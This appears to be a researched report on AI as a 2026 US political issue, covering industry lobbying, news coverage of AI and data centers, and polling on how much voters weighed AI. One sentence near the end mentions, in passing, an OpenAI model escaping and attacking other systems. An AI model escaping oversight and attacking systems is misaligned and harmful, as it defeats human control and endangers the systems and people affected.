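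Republican leaders tried again that fall to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, but in December they left preemption out of it. A few days later, Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. In it, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states, but he also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress.

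The industry was still fighting state rules in 2026, partly through its super PACs (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), states were still acting on their own at the end of September. California Governor Gavin Newsom had acted on a wave of technology bills, and Florida, a Republican state, was trying to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

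The midterm election was itself one obstacle to major legislation, and lobbyists could do little about it however much they spent. Joseph Hoefer, chief AI officer at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Bloomberg Government early in the year that a midterm leaves "less appetite to move sweeping legislation" because passing a bill could give the other party a victory.

### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers an explanation of when business lobbying works. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes, in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. These rules affect jobs and whole industries, but the public rarely pays attention to them. Politicians gain no votes by mastering the subject, so they defer to the people who know it best, usually the managers.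 Organized managers tended to get the rules they wanted, which Culpepper attributes to this deference and their lobbying capacity, not to campaign donations.

When an issue attracts public attention, politicians can win votes by standing up to business, and expertise matters less. Culpepper's contrasting example is executive pay, which angers voters. Public attention therefore weakens business lobbies, even if it doesn't always defeat them.

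On this account, a lot of lobbying is a sign that companies have a lot at stake, but not that voters care. Successful lobbying may even be a sign that they don't. By contrast, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, suggested to POGO that AI companies were spending "huge historic amounts" because Americans were demanding regulation.

The timing mostly favors Culpepper. In Public Citizen's count, the number of organizations lobbying on AI rose by 95 percent in 2023, 38 percent in 2024 and 25 percent in 2025. Lobbying grew fastest just after ChatGPT came out, when AI was almost absent from campaigns, and more slowly as the public began to notice data centers. Steinhauser may be right about the companies he was discussing, since the AI specialists spent more in the summer of 2026, when the backlash was strongest. Data center lobbying also fits his account better. The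 number of lobbyists who mentioned data centers more than doubled in 2024 and rose from 153 to 406 in 2025, as local opposition grew.

The 99 to 1 vote is harder for Culpepper's theory to explain. Few voters had heard of preemption in the summer of 2025, so by his theory the companies should have won easily. But the case differs from takeover law in several ways. The ban was in the most closely watched bill of the year and needed a recorded vote, whereas Culpepper found that managers do best when they can write the rules informally, away from legislatures. Business was also divided, because the music industry wanted states to keep protecting artists. The strongest opponents were governors and attorneys general, who didn't need voters to be interested because the ban would have taken away their own powers.

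Passing a law is also harder than stopping one. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the side with more money often failed to get its way, mainly because existing policy is hard to change. The companies needed a new law to get preemption, but they benefited from inaction on most other AI questions, and Congress did not act on them. At least 99 AI-related bills were before Congress by October 2026, about half of them aimed at reducing AI's harms, but binding federal safeguards had stalled.

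The companies also did better in less public settings. The Trump administration reversed a ban on selling some advanced AI chips to China after Nvidia raised its lobbying budget sevenfold in a year. In New York, Governor Hochul negotiated weaker terms for the RAISE Act before signing it. Both cases fit Culpepper's account, but neither proves that lobbying caused the outcome. Trump already wanted American companies to dominate the world market, and Nvidia's chief executive could appeal to him directly.

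If public attention weakens business lobbies, AI companies should have lost more often in 2026. They did on data centers, as governors who had courted the industry began restricting it, but mostly not in Washington. In September, even as the companies' own leaders warned of catastrophe, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate. Such attempts usually fail if a single senator objects, so a few reliable allies there can protect an industry despite widespread public anger. That month, the executives signed a voluntary accord with Trump on the safety of their most advanced models.

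## How much did news coverage treat AI as an election issue?

Nobody has published a count of the US news stories that treated AI as an issue in the 2026 election. The nearest substitutes are counts of stories that mention AI, studies of how those stories present it, and a public relations agency's tracking of data center news. They suggest that AI came up in election coverage mostly in connection with data centers, and that local coverage of data centers grew faster than national coverage.

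### How researchers count news

Researchers report keyword search results as a number of matching stories or as a share of all stories. They can search television the same way, using recordings from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library. Columbia Journalism Review used a tool that searches closed captions to find that anchors on CNN, MSNBC and Fox News had asked more than 27 times in one week whether Trump might be a dictator.

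The GDELT Project's *A First Glimpse At A New Era In Data-Driven Journalism* describes a newer tool that reads the text on the screen once a second and adds up the seconds in which a keyword is visible. The total includes headlines scrolling along the bottom, so "inflation" there counts even if the guests are discussing Iran.

Keyword searches let in many stories that aren't about AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, searched 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East for "AI" or "artificial intelligence." They got 48,201 articles from January 2022 to September 2024, some of them about Air India. They then had a language model name the three central topics of each article and kept the article only if AI was one of them, which left 8,924:

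8,924 ÷ 48,201 = 18.5 percent

More than four in five matches were false alarms or passing mentions. The filter also made mistakes, scoring 0.85 out of a perfect 1 on 100 hand-labeled articles. Articles about Air India presumably came mostly from Indian papers, so the error in American outlets may be smaller.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, lost stories for other reasons. They searched GDELT for 40 AI-related keywords and found 921,057 links to outlets in six countries. They then dropped aggregators, press-release services and other sites that weren't on a list of news sources, which left 178,172. They could download only 31,252 of those because the rest were missing or behind paywalls, so their sample leans toward free websites.

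Keyword counts include stories that mention AI only in passing. This error probably grows as companies keep adding AI to their products, which would distort the trend over time. Keyword searches also miss relevant stories, since a report on a county hearing about a data center may never use the term "AI." And when several local stations republish one NPR report, a count of links can treat it as several stories.

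### AI news from 2022 to 2026

Worldwide, coverage of generative AI surged after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* examined 141,509 articles from the following two years and found that attention driven by novelty gave way to a steadier level. The GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024) found that mentions of OpenAI on television had largely faded by April 2024, so chatbots were no longer big news there when that year's presidential campaign began in earnest.

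Much of the coverage was about companies and their products. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a report by the media-measurement firm Carma, covers 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 leading outlets in 37 markets. ChatGPT appeared in 36 percent of them. In *Perceptions of AI* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026, Carma saw the press shift from presenting AI as a "productivity tool" to presenting it as "strategic infrastructure." The latter term could equally mean data centers, chips or military systems. Both samples are global, and the published results don't separate out election stories.

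Couaran, Pathania and Nair (2026), in *Framing Generative AI Governance in Online News*, came closer to measuring political coverage. They collected 1,116,091 articles from November 2022 to June 2026, about 25,000 a month, that contained both a generative AI term and some sign of policy content. They tested each article for six frames, or angles from which a story presents its subject. An article qualified for a frame if it used the right keywords and its meaning, as measured by a language model, was close enough to the frame's.

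Only 16.6 percent of the articles fit the regulation frame, and Couaran and his colleagues think even that figure is probably too high, because they had searched for articles containing similar words. So most stories that combine AI with policy terms may not be about AI policy. But the test may be too strict, since 59 percent of the articles fit no frame at all.

Elections come into just one of the six frames, which covers deepfakes, disinformation and election integrity. Averaging the monthly scores, which show how much emphasis each frame received, gives this comparison:

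| Frame | 2024 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Risk and safety | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Jobs and economic competition | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Innovation and opportunity | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Rights and privacy | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Misinformation and election integrity | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The misinformation score peaked at 0.28 in July 2024, during the presidential campaign. This is consistent with the Abundance Institute's count of about 46,000 American articles that year on AI, deception and the election. By early 2026 the score was half its 2024 average, even though another national election was approaching. The press had apparently become less interested in AI as a way to cheat in elections.

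The table can't show whether interest in AI as a campaign issue took its place. It covers the whole world, ends in June 2026, and has no category for data centers.

### Compared with inflation, immigration and war

The GDELT Project has published airtime figures for CNN, MSNBC (now MS NOW) and Fox News from January 2025 to early June 2026. AI, data centers and health care aren't among the topics. The figures still show how much attention cable news gave to issues that AI had to compete with:

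| Words on screen | Hours |
|---|---|
| Trump | 8,360 |
| Iran | 1,980 |
| Immigration | 467 |
| Gaza | 370 |
| Drones | 113 |
| Inflation | 81 |
| Diversity programs | 69 |
| The White House ballroom | 47 |

The three networks broadcast for about 37,900 hours in that period, so Trump's name was on screen for 22 percent of that time and the word "inflation" for 0.2 percent. Iran, which was at war in June 2025 and again from February 28, 2026, got 24 times as much airtime as inflation. The ballroom Trump was building at the White House got more than half as much airtime as inflation.

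The figure for inflation is too low because the search left out "prices," "affordability" and "cost of living." The immigration search left out "ICE," "border" and "deportation," while almost any story about Iran names the country. The GDELT Project also warns that its software misreads some on-screen text and that the results are preliminary.

Inflation's share of cable coverage would still be far below Iran's even if the true figure were five times higher. Yet the cost of living was one of the two most common subjects of congressional campaign ads by October. People learn about prices at the store, so an issue can matter a lot in an election without much cable coverage. If someone does publish a figure for AI coverage, a low one wouldn't prove that voters ignored AI, and a high one could come from stock market news.

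### How the stories presented AI

American coverage of AI is more negative than coverage elsewhere, but American news is negative in general. Piper and Pearman estimated that 33.1 percent of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with about 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. Among articles from the same North American outlets that contained the term "AI" but were about something else, 40.8 percent were negative. Because those articles all contained the term, they aren't a random sample of the news.

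Piper and Pearman also had language models state the moral of each story. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than others to have a cautionary moral, such as a lesson about risk or greed. Adjusting for the general negativity of the coverage cut the gap to 5 points. Of the industries mentioned in North American AI stories, politics had the most negative coverage.

Their sample of articles ends in September 2024, before most of the data center backlash. An earlier study, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), compared coverage from the six months before and after ChatGPT's release, using 5,846 articles. Piper and Pearman cite it as evidence that coverage was already becoming more negative.

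Allaham and colleagues used a language model to sort the harms described in 7,893 articles into seven categories. The articles came from 69 American websites and were published between January 2022 and October 2024. Each could fall into several categories. The most common, found in 37 percent of the articles, was economic and environmental harm, which includes inequality. Misuse by bad actors, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, came next with 31 percent. Failures and dangers of AI systems themselves, including the possibility that people lose control of them, came up in 20 percent.

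### Partisan outlets

Allaham and colleagues used ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check to compare outlets by their politics:

| Harm described | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misuse by bad actors | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The right-wing outlets wrote about discrimination more often than the left-wing ones, but they often meant discrimination against conservatives. They complained that the government wanted to "make AI woke" or that chatbots favored liberal newspapers. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of color and a pregnant woman whom police arrested because of a faulty facial recognition match. Only about 460 of the articles came from right-wing outlets, so those percentages are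 less precise.

Stories about woke chatbots fit easily into existing party arguments, but data centers split conservative media. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that monitors conservative outlets, reported that some right-wing commentators said data centers "deserve the rap they're getting," while others wanted to keep building them (*Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers*). Berger's *Right-wing media are fracturing over widespread backlash to data centers* reported that Fox News and Fox Business gave airtime to the investor Kevin O'Leary, who said the local activists opposing his Utah data center were proxies for the Chinese government. Other conservative hosts mocked the claim or said much of the opposition was grassroots.

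Media Matters' *Fox Business is framing local data center opposition as a threat* reports that in 2025 and early 2026 the network sometimes explained the opposition by pointing to water, electricity and zoning. Later it more often presented the opponents as a threat to American competitiveness or national security. Media Matters selects its examples and has a political interest in finding fault with Fox, so its reports are better evidence that the network aired these arguments than of how often it did.

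### Local reporting on data centers

Local coverage of data centers rose by 186 percent in a year, according to *Media trends analysis* (2026), a report on the third quarter by the public relations agency Be There Before. The agency also says that local coverage "outpaced" national coverage by 116 percent in the latest month, which could mean that it was more than twice as large or only that it grew faster. The negative share of all data center coverage rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year, which the agency attributes to local stories about residents' resistance. Some national reporters had told the agency that their readers were tiring of the subject.

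The agency publishes percentages without the number of stories behind them or a list of outlets, and it sells communications advice to companies that might worry about such stories. The trend it reports is plausible, because there were many more projects and protests to cover. Berger found in *Local news coverage shows Trump's pledge to electricity ratepayers* that local outlets in both red and blue states reported complaints that went well beyond electricity prices.

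A story about a data center zoning hearing is political even if it never mentions a candidate, because readers learn which officials will decide and when, and some of those officials will be on a ballot. Counting only stories that contain "AI" and "election" would leave out most of these, so it would probably understate how much political coverage data centers received.

### The national election story

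By August 2026, national reporters were presenting data centers as a major campaign issue, although data centers were still a minor subject in campaign ads. NPR introduced Keith's August 8 report by saying that data centers were beginning to "dominate campaigns." Reporters had good reasons to give the issue more attention than the ads did, since politicians in both parties were changing their positions on it and it was newer than familiar ad topics such as taxes.

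The pattern continued after the vote. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) pointed to Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centers and won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, ending long Republican control. Newsweek published a scorecard of lawmakers' positions on AI and held a panel called "The AI Election" on November 10. Panelist Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, said AI was "the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote," according to Mills (2026) in Newsweek's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

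### What came up in the debates

No one has published a count of the questions that moderators asked about AI in the 2026 debates. The available accounts mostly describe candidates bringing up data centers themselves. In a Georgia Senate debate in October, the Democrat Jon Ossoff attacked his opponent, Mike Collins, over the Republican tax bill, saying Collins had voted to take money from hospitals and "give it instead to data center developers," according to Roll Call's *Data center anxiety plays out in Senate campaign debates* (2026). Collins replied that he favored local control.

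In Maine, the Democrat Troy Jackson criticized Senator Susan Collins over data centers. Collins cited her support for Jon Husted's bill to protect households from higher rates, and blamed Jackson, a former president of the state Senate, for Maine's high energy prices. Gurley (2026), in *Downvoting Data Centers in Maine*, reported that a protester brought up data centers again in the final debate.

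In both states, the candidates argued about who pays for health care or electricity and used data centers as an example. Roll Call judged that data centers were "not the central issue of most campaigns" and that Democrats often used them as a stand-in for fears about the economy. That is still more attention than AI got in the 2024 presidential debates.

A count of moderators' questions would be a useful measure of salience, because moderators have time for only a dozen or so subjects. But it would measure what journalists think voters should hear about rather than what voters care about.

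### Did coverage lead or follow public concern?

Coverage of data centers and opposition to them rose together in 2026. News stories about data centers increased by 51 percent in six months, according to Be There Before. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38 to 50 percent, according to Pew Research Center surveys cited by Roll Call. Desjardins and Anderson reported that opposition to data centers rose from 49 to 61 percent in Annenberg center polls between early in the year and the summer.

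According to agenda-setting theory, news coverage should have risen before public concern. Testing that requires monthly figures for both coverage and concern. If coverage in March predicted concern in April better than concern in March predicted coverage in April, coverage probably came first. Each of these polls has only two data points, and the agency's percentages compare one period with another, so they can't show which came first.

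Only 8 percent of data center opponents lived near one, according to Fortune's *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (2026). The other 92 percent must have learned about the problem some other way, and the news is a likely source. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study in which support for AI depended partly on trust in the media and on conversations with other people.

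Be There Before found that online discussion of data centers grew by 157 percent in six months, three times as fast as news coverage. People may have been sharing news stories, or they may have been posting about local disputes before reporters did.

A household can be a hundred miles from the nearest data center and still share a power market with it, as New Jersey households did with data centers in Virginia. Those households saw for themselves that their electricity bills had gone up, but the bills didn't show the cause. They would have needed the news, a campaign ad or a neighbor to connect the increase to data centers.

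Most likely, residents near proposed data centers organized first, and local reporters then covered their meetings and protests. Reports of these fights probably went on to reach people with no data center nearby, whose concern may have come after the coverage.

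## How much weight did voters give AI?

When pollsters in 2026 made people name the one issue that mattered most, no more than about 3 percent chose AI or data centers. Yet in the November exit poll, over half of voters called AI data centers a major factor in their vote. Both results can be right, because only the first kind of question makes people weigh AI against every other issue.

### Answers in people's own words

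For the July round of its monthly "most important problem" question, Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone from July 1 to 19. The results have no category called AI. The closest is "Advancement of computers/technology." The figures below, in percent, come from the July report and from Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, which runs through September:

| Problem named in 2026 | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
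|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 11 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| Immigration | 10 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Health care | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Abortion | <0.5 | 1 | 1 | <0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Computers and technology | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Technology never rose above 1 percent, and in most months it was under half a percent, or fewer than six people in a sample of 1,200. Gallup (2026) found much the same in the last two months of 2025. By this measure, AI was about as prominent as abortion, slightly less prominent than health care and far less prominent than the cost of living and immigration.

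The two 1 percent readings in August and September might look like the start of a rise, but they are too small to tell. Gallup gives a margin of error of 4 points either way, which applies to answers near 50 percent and implies that the sample is as precise as a simple random one of about 600 people. For an answer near 1 percent, the margin is:

1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 600) = 0.008, or 0.8 points

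A move from 0.4 to 1 percent is within that margin. A jump to 4 percent would probably have stood out, as immigration did when it rose from 10 to 20 percent between January and February.

Some answers about AI may have been counted in other categories. "AI is taking our jobs" might be counted under unemployment, which 1 percent named in September, or among the 5 percent of miscellaneous non-economic answers. Even if all of those people had been talking about AI, the total would be about 7 percent, still below immigration. The timing is a more serious limitation. Interviews began on September 1, so many probably took place before Dario Amodei's warning about AI agents, and all took place before October's advertising.

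From July 6 to 12, the Pew Research Center asked 3,554 adults which one subject they most wanted their local congressional candidates to discuss, according to Butler (2026), in *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms*. This question should have been more favorable to a new issue like AI, because people might name a subject that candidates had neglected.

Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) reports the issues that registered voters named. The cost of living led with 15 percent, followed by government ethics and reform with 9, immigration with 7 and health care with 5. Pew lists only answers that reached 4 percent, and neither AI nor abortion did. The listed answers add up to 58 percent, so the other 42 percent of voters named something less common or gave no answer. AI's share could be anywhere from almost zero to just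 under 4 percent.

### Choosing from a list

In February 2026, the polling firm Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters to pick the country's single biggest issue from a list. The 15 options included drug abuse and race relations but not AI. A July poll published by Puck (2026), a news outlet, had the same 15 options plus AI, and also asked for a second choice:

| Issue, July 2026 | First choice | First or second choice |
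|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 29% | 45% |
| Immigration | 10% | 18% |
| Health care | 5% | 13% |
| Artificial intelligence | 2% | 4% |
| Abortion | 1% | 2% |

AI was the first choice of 2 percent of voters, tied with the environment and ahead of taxes, education and gun rights. That is a better showing than the percentage alone suggests, since most of the 16 issues got almost no first choices. Cost of living, political corruption, democracy, immigration, and jobs and the economy together took 75 percent.

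Few people seem to have wanted to pick AI before it was added to the list. "Something else" was the first choice of 3 percent both in February, when AI wasn't listed, and in July, when it was.

In another pre-election poll, Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026), likely voters chose the issue that would decide their vote. Forty-eight percent chose the economy, 17 percent immigration and 11 percent health care. AI was not among the issues the pollster listed as receiving at least 1 percent. Energy policy, which voters angry about data centers might have chosen, received 1 percent.

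In an October NBC News poll, 3 percent of voters chose AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country, and the cost of living had the largest share, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, and AI came last with 1 percent, as Mills reported. These results don't show that interest in AI faded in the last weeks, because the two polls asked different questions and offered different lists of issues.

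These polls are also too small to describe the people who did choose AI. One percent of a sample of 1,200 is 12 people, too few to compare by age or state. The AP Voter Poll included about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), so 1 percent of its sample would be about 800 people. If AI has an issue public, a survey of that size that offered AI as an answer could show who belongs to it.

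Political professionals had expected similar results. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms. Ninety-three percent picked inflation and the cost of living, 37 percent health care, 18 percent immigration and 6 percent AI or data centers. Democratic and Republican staff hardly differed on AI, at 7 and 5 percent. The survey came months before governors and candidates began to reverse their positions on data centers, which suggests that many in Washington still saw the subject as a local one.

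### Rating data centers on their own

The largest figure for AI comes from the exit poll. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though "not the most crucial issue." Reason, citing NBC's exit poll page, likewise reports that a majority called AI data centers either crucial or a major factor. CBS and NBC have shared an exit poll in past elections, so both reports probably describe the same question.

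For comparison, Gallup (2024) asked registered voters how important the candidates' positions on a list of issues would be to their vote. Voters rated each issue separately and did not have to choose among them. Ninety percent called the economy extremely or very important, 85 percent said so of democracy, and 83 percent of terrorism and national security. Those shares add up to 258 percent, so the average voter gave about 2.6 of these three issues one of the top two ratings.

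Many voters call even the issues at the bottom of such lists important. In Gallup's survey for the 2018 midterms, 80 percent of voters called health care extremely or very important, 78 percent said the same of the economy, and at least seven in ten did so for gun policy and taxes. Climate change and the investigation into Russian involvement in the 2016 election ranked last, but roughly half of voters considered them important.

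A share of over half would put AI data centers near the bottom of that 2018 list. The comparison is rough because the surveys were eight years apart and used different phrases, "a major factor" and "very important". A fair comparison for 2026 would need the share of voters in the same exit poll who called prices, immigration, health care and abortion a major factor. Gallup's late-October survey found that the economy, health care and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

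### Where the 56 percent came from

A headline that circulated after the election said that 56 percent of voters had cited AI in their vote. EPIC's *Tech Insider* (2026), a short November 6 post by the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, repeats that headline from an article on the site Tech Insider. The post also quotes a paragraph about Elon Musk's donations to Republicans, but it doesn't cite a survey.

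The exit poll is the most likely source, because it was the prominent survey that week with a majority result of this kind, and 56 percent fits "over half." A Hart Research poll also found a 56 percent majority, who said Trump and Republicans put data centers ahead of the American people, but it can't be the source because Climate Power published it on November 23.

If the number does come from the exit poll, the headline changed its meaning in two ways. It referred to "AI," but voters had rated AI data centers, which many may have seen as a question about land and electricity. The word "cite" also suggests that voters raised the subject themselves, when they were answering a question about data centers. Almost none of the people in the Gallup and Pew surveys raised the subject when they had the chance.

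### How 1 percent and over half can both be right

Under the standard model of issue voting, the two figures hardly conflict. A voter might give prices a weight of 0.4, Trump 0.25, health care 0.2 and data centers 0.15. This voter would name prices if a pollster asked for the one issue that decided the vote, but could honestly call data centers a major factor if asked only about them.

Now suppose that 55 percent of the electorate is like this voter and the other 45 percent gives data centers no weight at all. The rating question finds 55 percent, and the choice from a list finds zero. The average weight on data centers is:

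0.55 × 0.15 = 0.08

These numbers are invented, but they show why neither survey figure estimates the weight. In the example, data centers make up about a twelfth of what matters to the average voter, which is far below a majority but well above zero. A list shows only the issue each person weights most, while a rating question counts an issue with a weight of 0.15 the same as one with a weight of 0.9.

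Some of the people who told NBC that the cost of living was their top issue were probably angry about data centers too. Christian Britschgi, who wrote the Reason article, makes this point, arguing that voters' main worry about data centers is their effect on electricity prices. But the cost of living also covers groceries, rent and gasoline, and few people name energy when polls count it separately. In September, 4 percent of Gallup's respondents named fuel or oil prices, and fewer than half a percent named energy supplies.

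### Which question comes closest to the vote?

Asking people to choose one issue resembles voting more than asking them to rate each issue, because voters also have to weigh issues against each other. Asking what decided their own vote, as Cygnal did, comes closer still than asking about the country. Ratings of one issue at a time have the worst record. Niemi and Bartels found decades ago that such ratings added almost nothing to predictions of how people voted.

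Even the best of these questions relies on people knowing why they voted as they did. A loyal Democrat who would never have voted Republican can truthfully answer "health care" even though the issue didn't change their vote. The share of votes that AI changed could therefore be lower than Cygnal's 1 percent, if some of the people who named AI would have voted the same way regardless, or higher, if AI tipped voters who named another issue.

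In the exit poll, most voters who opposed having a data center built in their community backed Democrats, and CBS News concluded that the opposition had benefited the party's candidates. But most Republicans also opposed a local data center, and they still voted mainly for their party's candidates.

Opposition to data centers can be linked to voting Democratic even if it changed no votes. Suppose 52 of 100 voters chose the Democrat and 48 the Republican, all for reasons unrelated to data centers. If 85 percent of the Democratic voters and 65 percent of the Republican voters oppose data centers, that is about 44 and 31 people. Democrats then win 59 percent of the people who oppose data centers, compared with 52 percent of all voters.

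To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare voters who share a party and a view of Trump but differ on data centers. They would also need to know whether the candidates in each race differed on data centers. A Michigan Republican who opposed data centers could vote for Mike Rogers, who wanted a moratorium, without having to choose between party and issue. Republican opponents may therefore have stayed loyal as much because of the candidates available as because they gave the issue little weight.

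Britschgi also mentions evidence against his own argument. An analysis of ads and results that circulated the day after the vote found that Democrats who made data centers prominent in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. He responds that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. The comparison also has a selection problem, because spending on data center ads was heaviest in Ohio and other contested states, where Democrats win by less than in safe states whatever their ads are about.

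### Age, party and education

So few people name AI as the most important problem that the published breakdowns by group cover worry and trust rather than importance. Gallup reports its open-ended answers by age, party and education, but fewer than six people named technology in July, too few to compare groups. The breakdowns are more useful for larger issues such as immigration, which 24 percent of Republicans and 5 percent of Democrats named as the most important problem that month. Among people with a college degree, 10 percent named it, compared with 13 percent of those without any college.

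Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do. In a poll for The Economist from September 18 to 21, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans said AI's risks were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The interviews began four days after Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, which may have widened the gap between the parties.

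Part of the gap between Democrats and Republicans may have nothing to do with AI. Democrats gave most issues greater importance than Republicans did in Gallup's October survey, and they also gave higher ratings on average in 2018. Both surveys were taken in midterm years with Trump in office, and people who are unhappy with the government tend to find more things wrong.

Age groups differ most on which party to trust. In a New York Times/Siena poll described in Axios's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026), voters aged 18 to 29 preferred Democrats on AI by 32 points, while those aged 45 to 64 preferred Republicans by 15. Men preferred Republicans by 14 points and women preferred Democrats by 6. These gaps look like the usual ones between the parties' supporters. The AP Voter Poll suggests that young voters were also less likely to back House Republicans than they had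 been to support Trump in 2024, so their preference on AI may follow from their general preference for Democrats.

### Which party did voters trust?

Neither party had a secure advantage on AI, and the answer changed with the question. These are the four published readings from the second half of the year:

| Poll | When | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | July | Which party they agreed with on AI policy | 51% neither |
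| Hart Research | August | The parties on AI data centers, battleground voters | No edge |
| New York Times/Siena | September | Which party they trusted more on AI | Republicans 42%, Democrats 40% |
| Hart Research | After the election | The parties on AI data centers, battleground voters | Democrats ahead by 21 points |

The Republican lead on AI in September was within the poll's margin of error, but Democrats led on every other issue in the survey, by 7 points on the economy and immigration, 8 on the cost of living and 10 on the deficit. Republicans therefore did 10 points better on AI than on the cost of living. Rothschild thought Republicans might have a small opportunity to gain if AI became more important to voters. The poll came out on September 15, one day after Trump's posts about the hoax, so most of the interviews must have taken place before the posts.

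In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey, 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI. That is about twice the share on economic policy, where 37 percent agreed with Democrats and 36 percent with Republicans, leaving at most 27 percent who agreed with neither. Only 18 percent did not pick a party in the New York Times/Siena poll, presumably because the question pushed people toward one, so Pew's figure may be more useful. A voter who agrees with neither party on AI has little reason to base their vote on it, however worried they are.

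By the end of the campaign, Democrats seem to have won the argument over data centers, at least in the places where they made it. Climate Power, a climate advocacy group, announced that a survey by Hart found battleground voters preferred Democrats on the issue by 21 points, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The group calls the survey an exit poll, but Hart conducted it after the election. Respondents blamed AI data centers more than oil and gas companies or Trump for making energy prices worse.

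Climate Power also cites AdImpact figures showing that Democrats spent $234 million on ads that mentioned AI data centers and Republicans spent $71 million. Including other sponsors, the total was $311 million in 137 races. That is well above the $173 million AdImpact had given Axios for the general election, probably because it covers more of the cycle and counts ads that mention data centers only in passing.

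The group promotes clean energy and wants Democrats in Congress to act on data centers, so it might not have published a poll with disappointing results. Other things besides the ads also changed between August and November. The network exit poll found that voters heavily preferred Democrats on economics and almost every other issue (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*). Some of the 21 points may reflect this general preference for Democrats.

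NJTODAY.NEWS's report is about data centers and the New York Times/Siena poll was about AI, so comparing them can't show that trust on AI itself moved toward Democrats after September. A voter could easily trust Democrats to hold down electricity bills and Republicans to stay ahead of China in AI.

### Did AI matter more as the year went on?

Worry about AI rose in 2026, and in September YouGov described concerns as rising quickly. The share of workers who worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose from 20 to 27 percent in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). In October, 64 percent of Americans told the AP-NORC Center that AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

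Polls that ask people to rank their concerns don't show a matching rise, but they are not well suited to detecting one. Gallup's is the only series that asked the same question throughout the year, and its figure for AI rose from under half a percent to 1 percent, a change that could be due to chance. Polls that offered a list of issues put AI at 2 percent in July, 3 percent in October and 1 percent in November, but each used different wording and options. A person can also become much more worried about AI without moving it up their list, if they have become more worried about prices or war as well.

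### The case that AI was marginal

Polls by different firms using different methods suggest that voters gave AI little weight. AI never passed 1 percent of answers in nine months of Gallup polling, fell below Pew's 4 percent cutoff, and finished last in Cygnal's survey of what drove votes. It ranked this low even though, in those months, OpenAI's model escaped and attacked other systems, candidates in both parties denounced data centers, and the national press treated data centers as a leading campaign issue.

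Campaign operatives came to a similar conclusion. According to Reason, Democratic and Republican operatives told the New York Post just before the election that messages against data centers were performing poorly, and candidates were starting to talk about other things. These operatives came from both parties and spoke before the results, whereas operatives often explain a disappointing message after the fact.

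On this view, the exit poll's majority shows only that people will agree that an unpopular thing mattered when asked about it. Voters can also feel strongly about a subject that didn't decide their vote. For example, when Cygnal asked in its own survey which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Politicians could read that as permission to regulate AI, while still expecting prices to decide whether they win.

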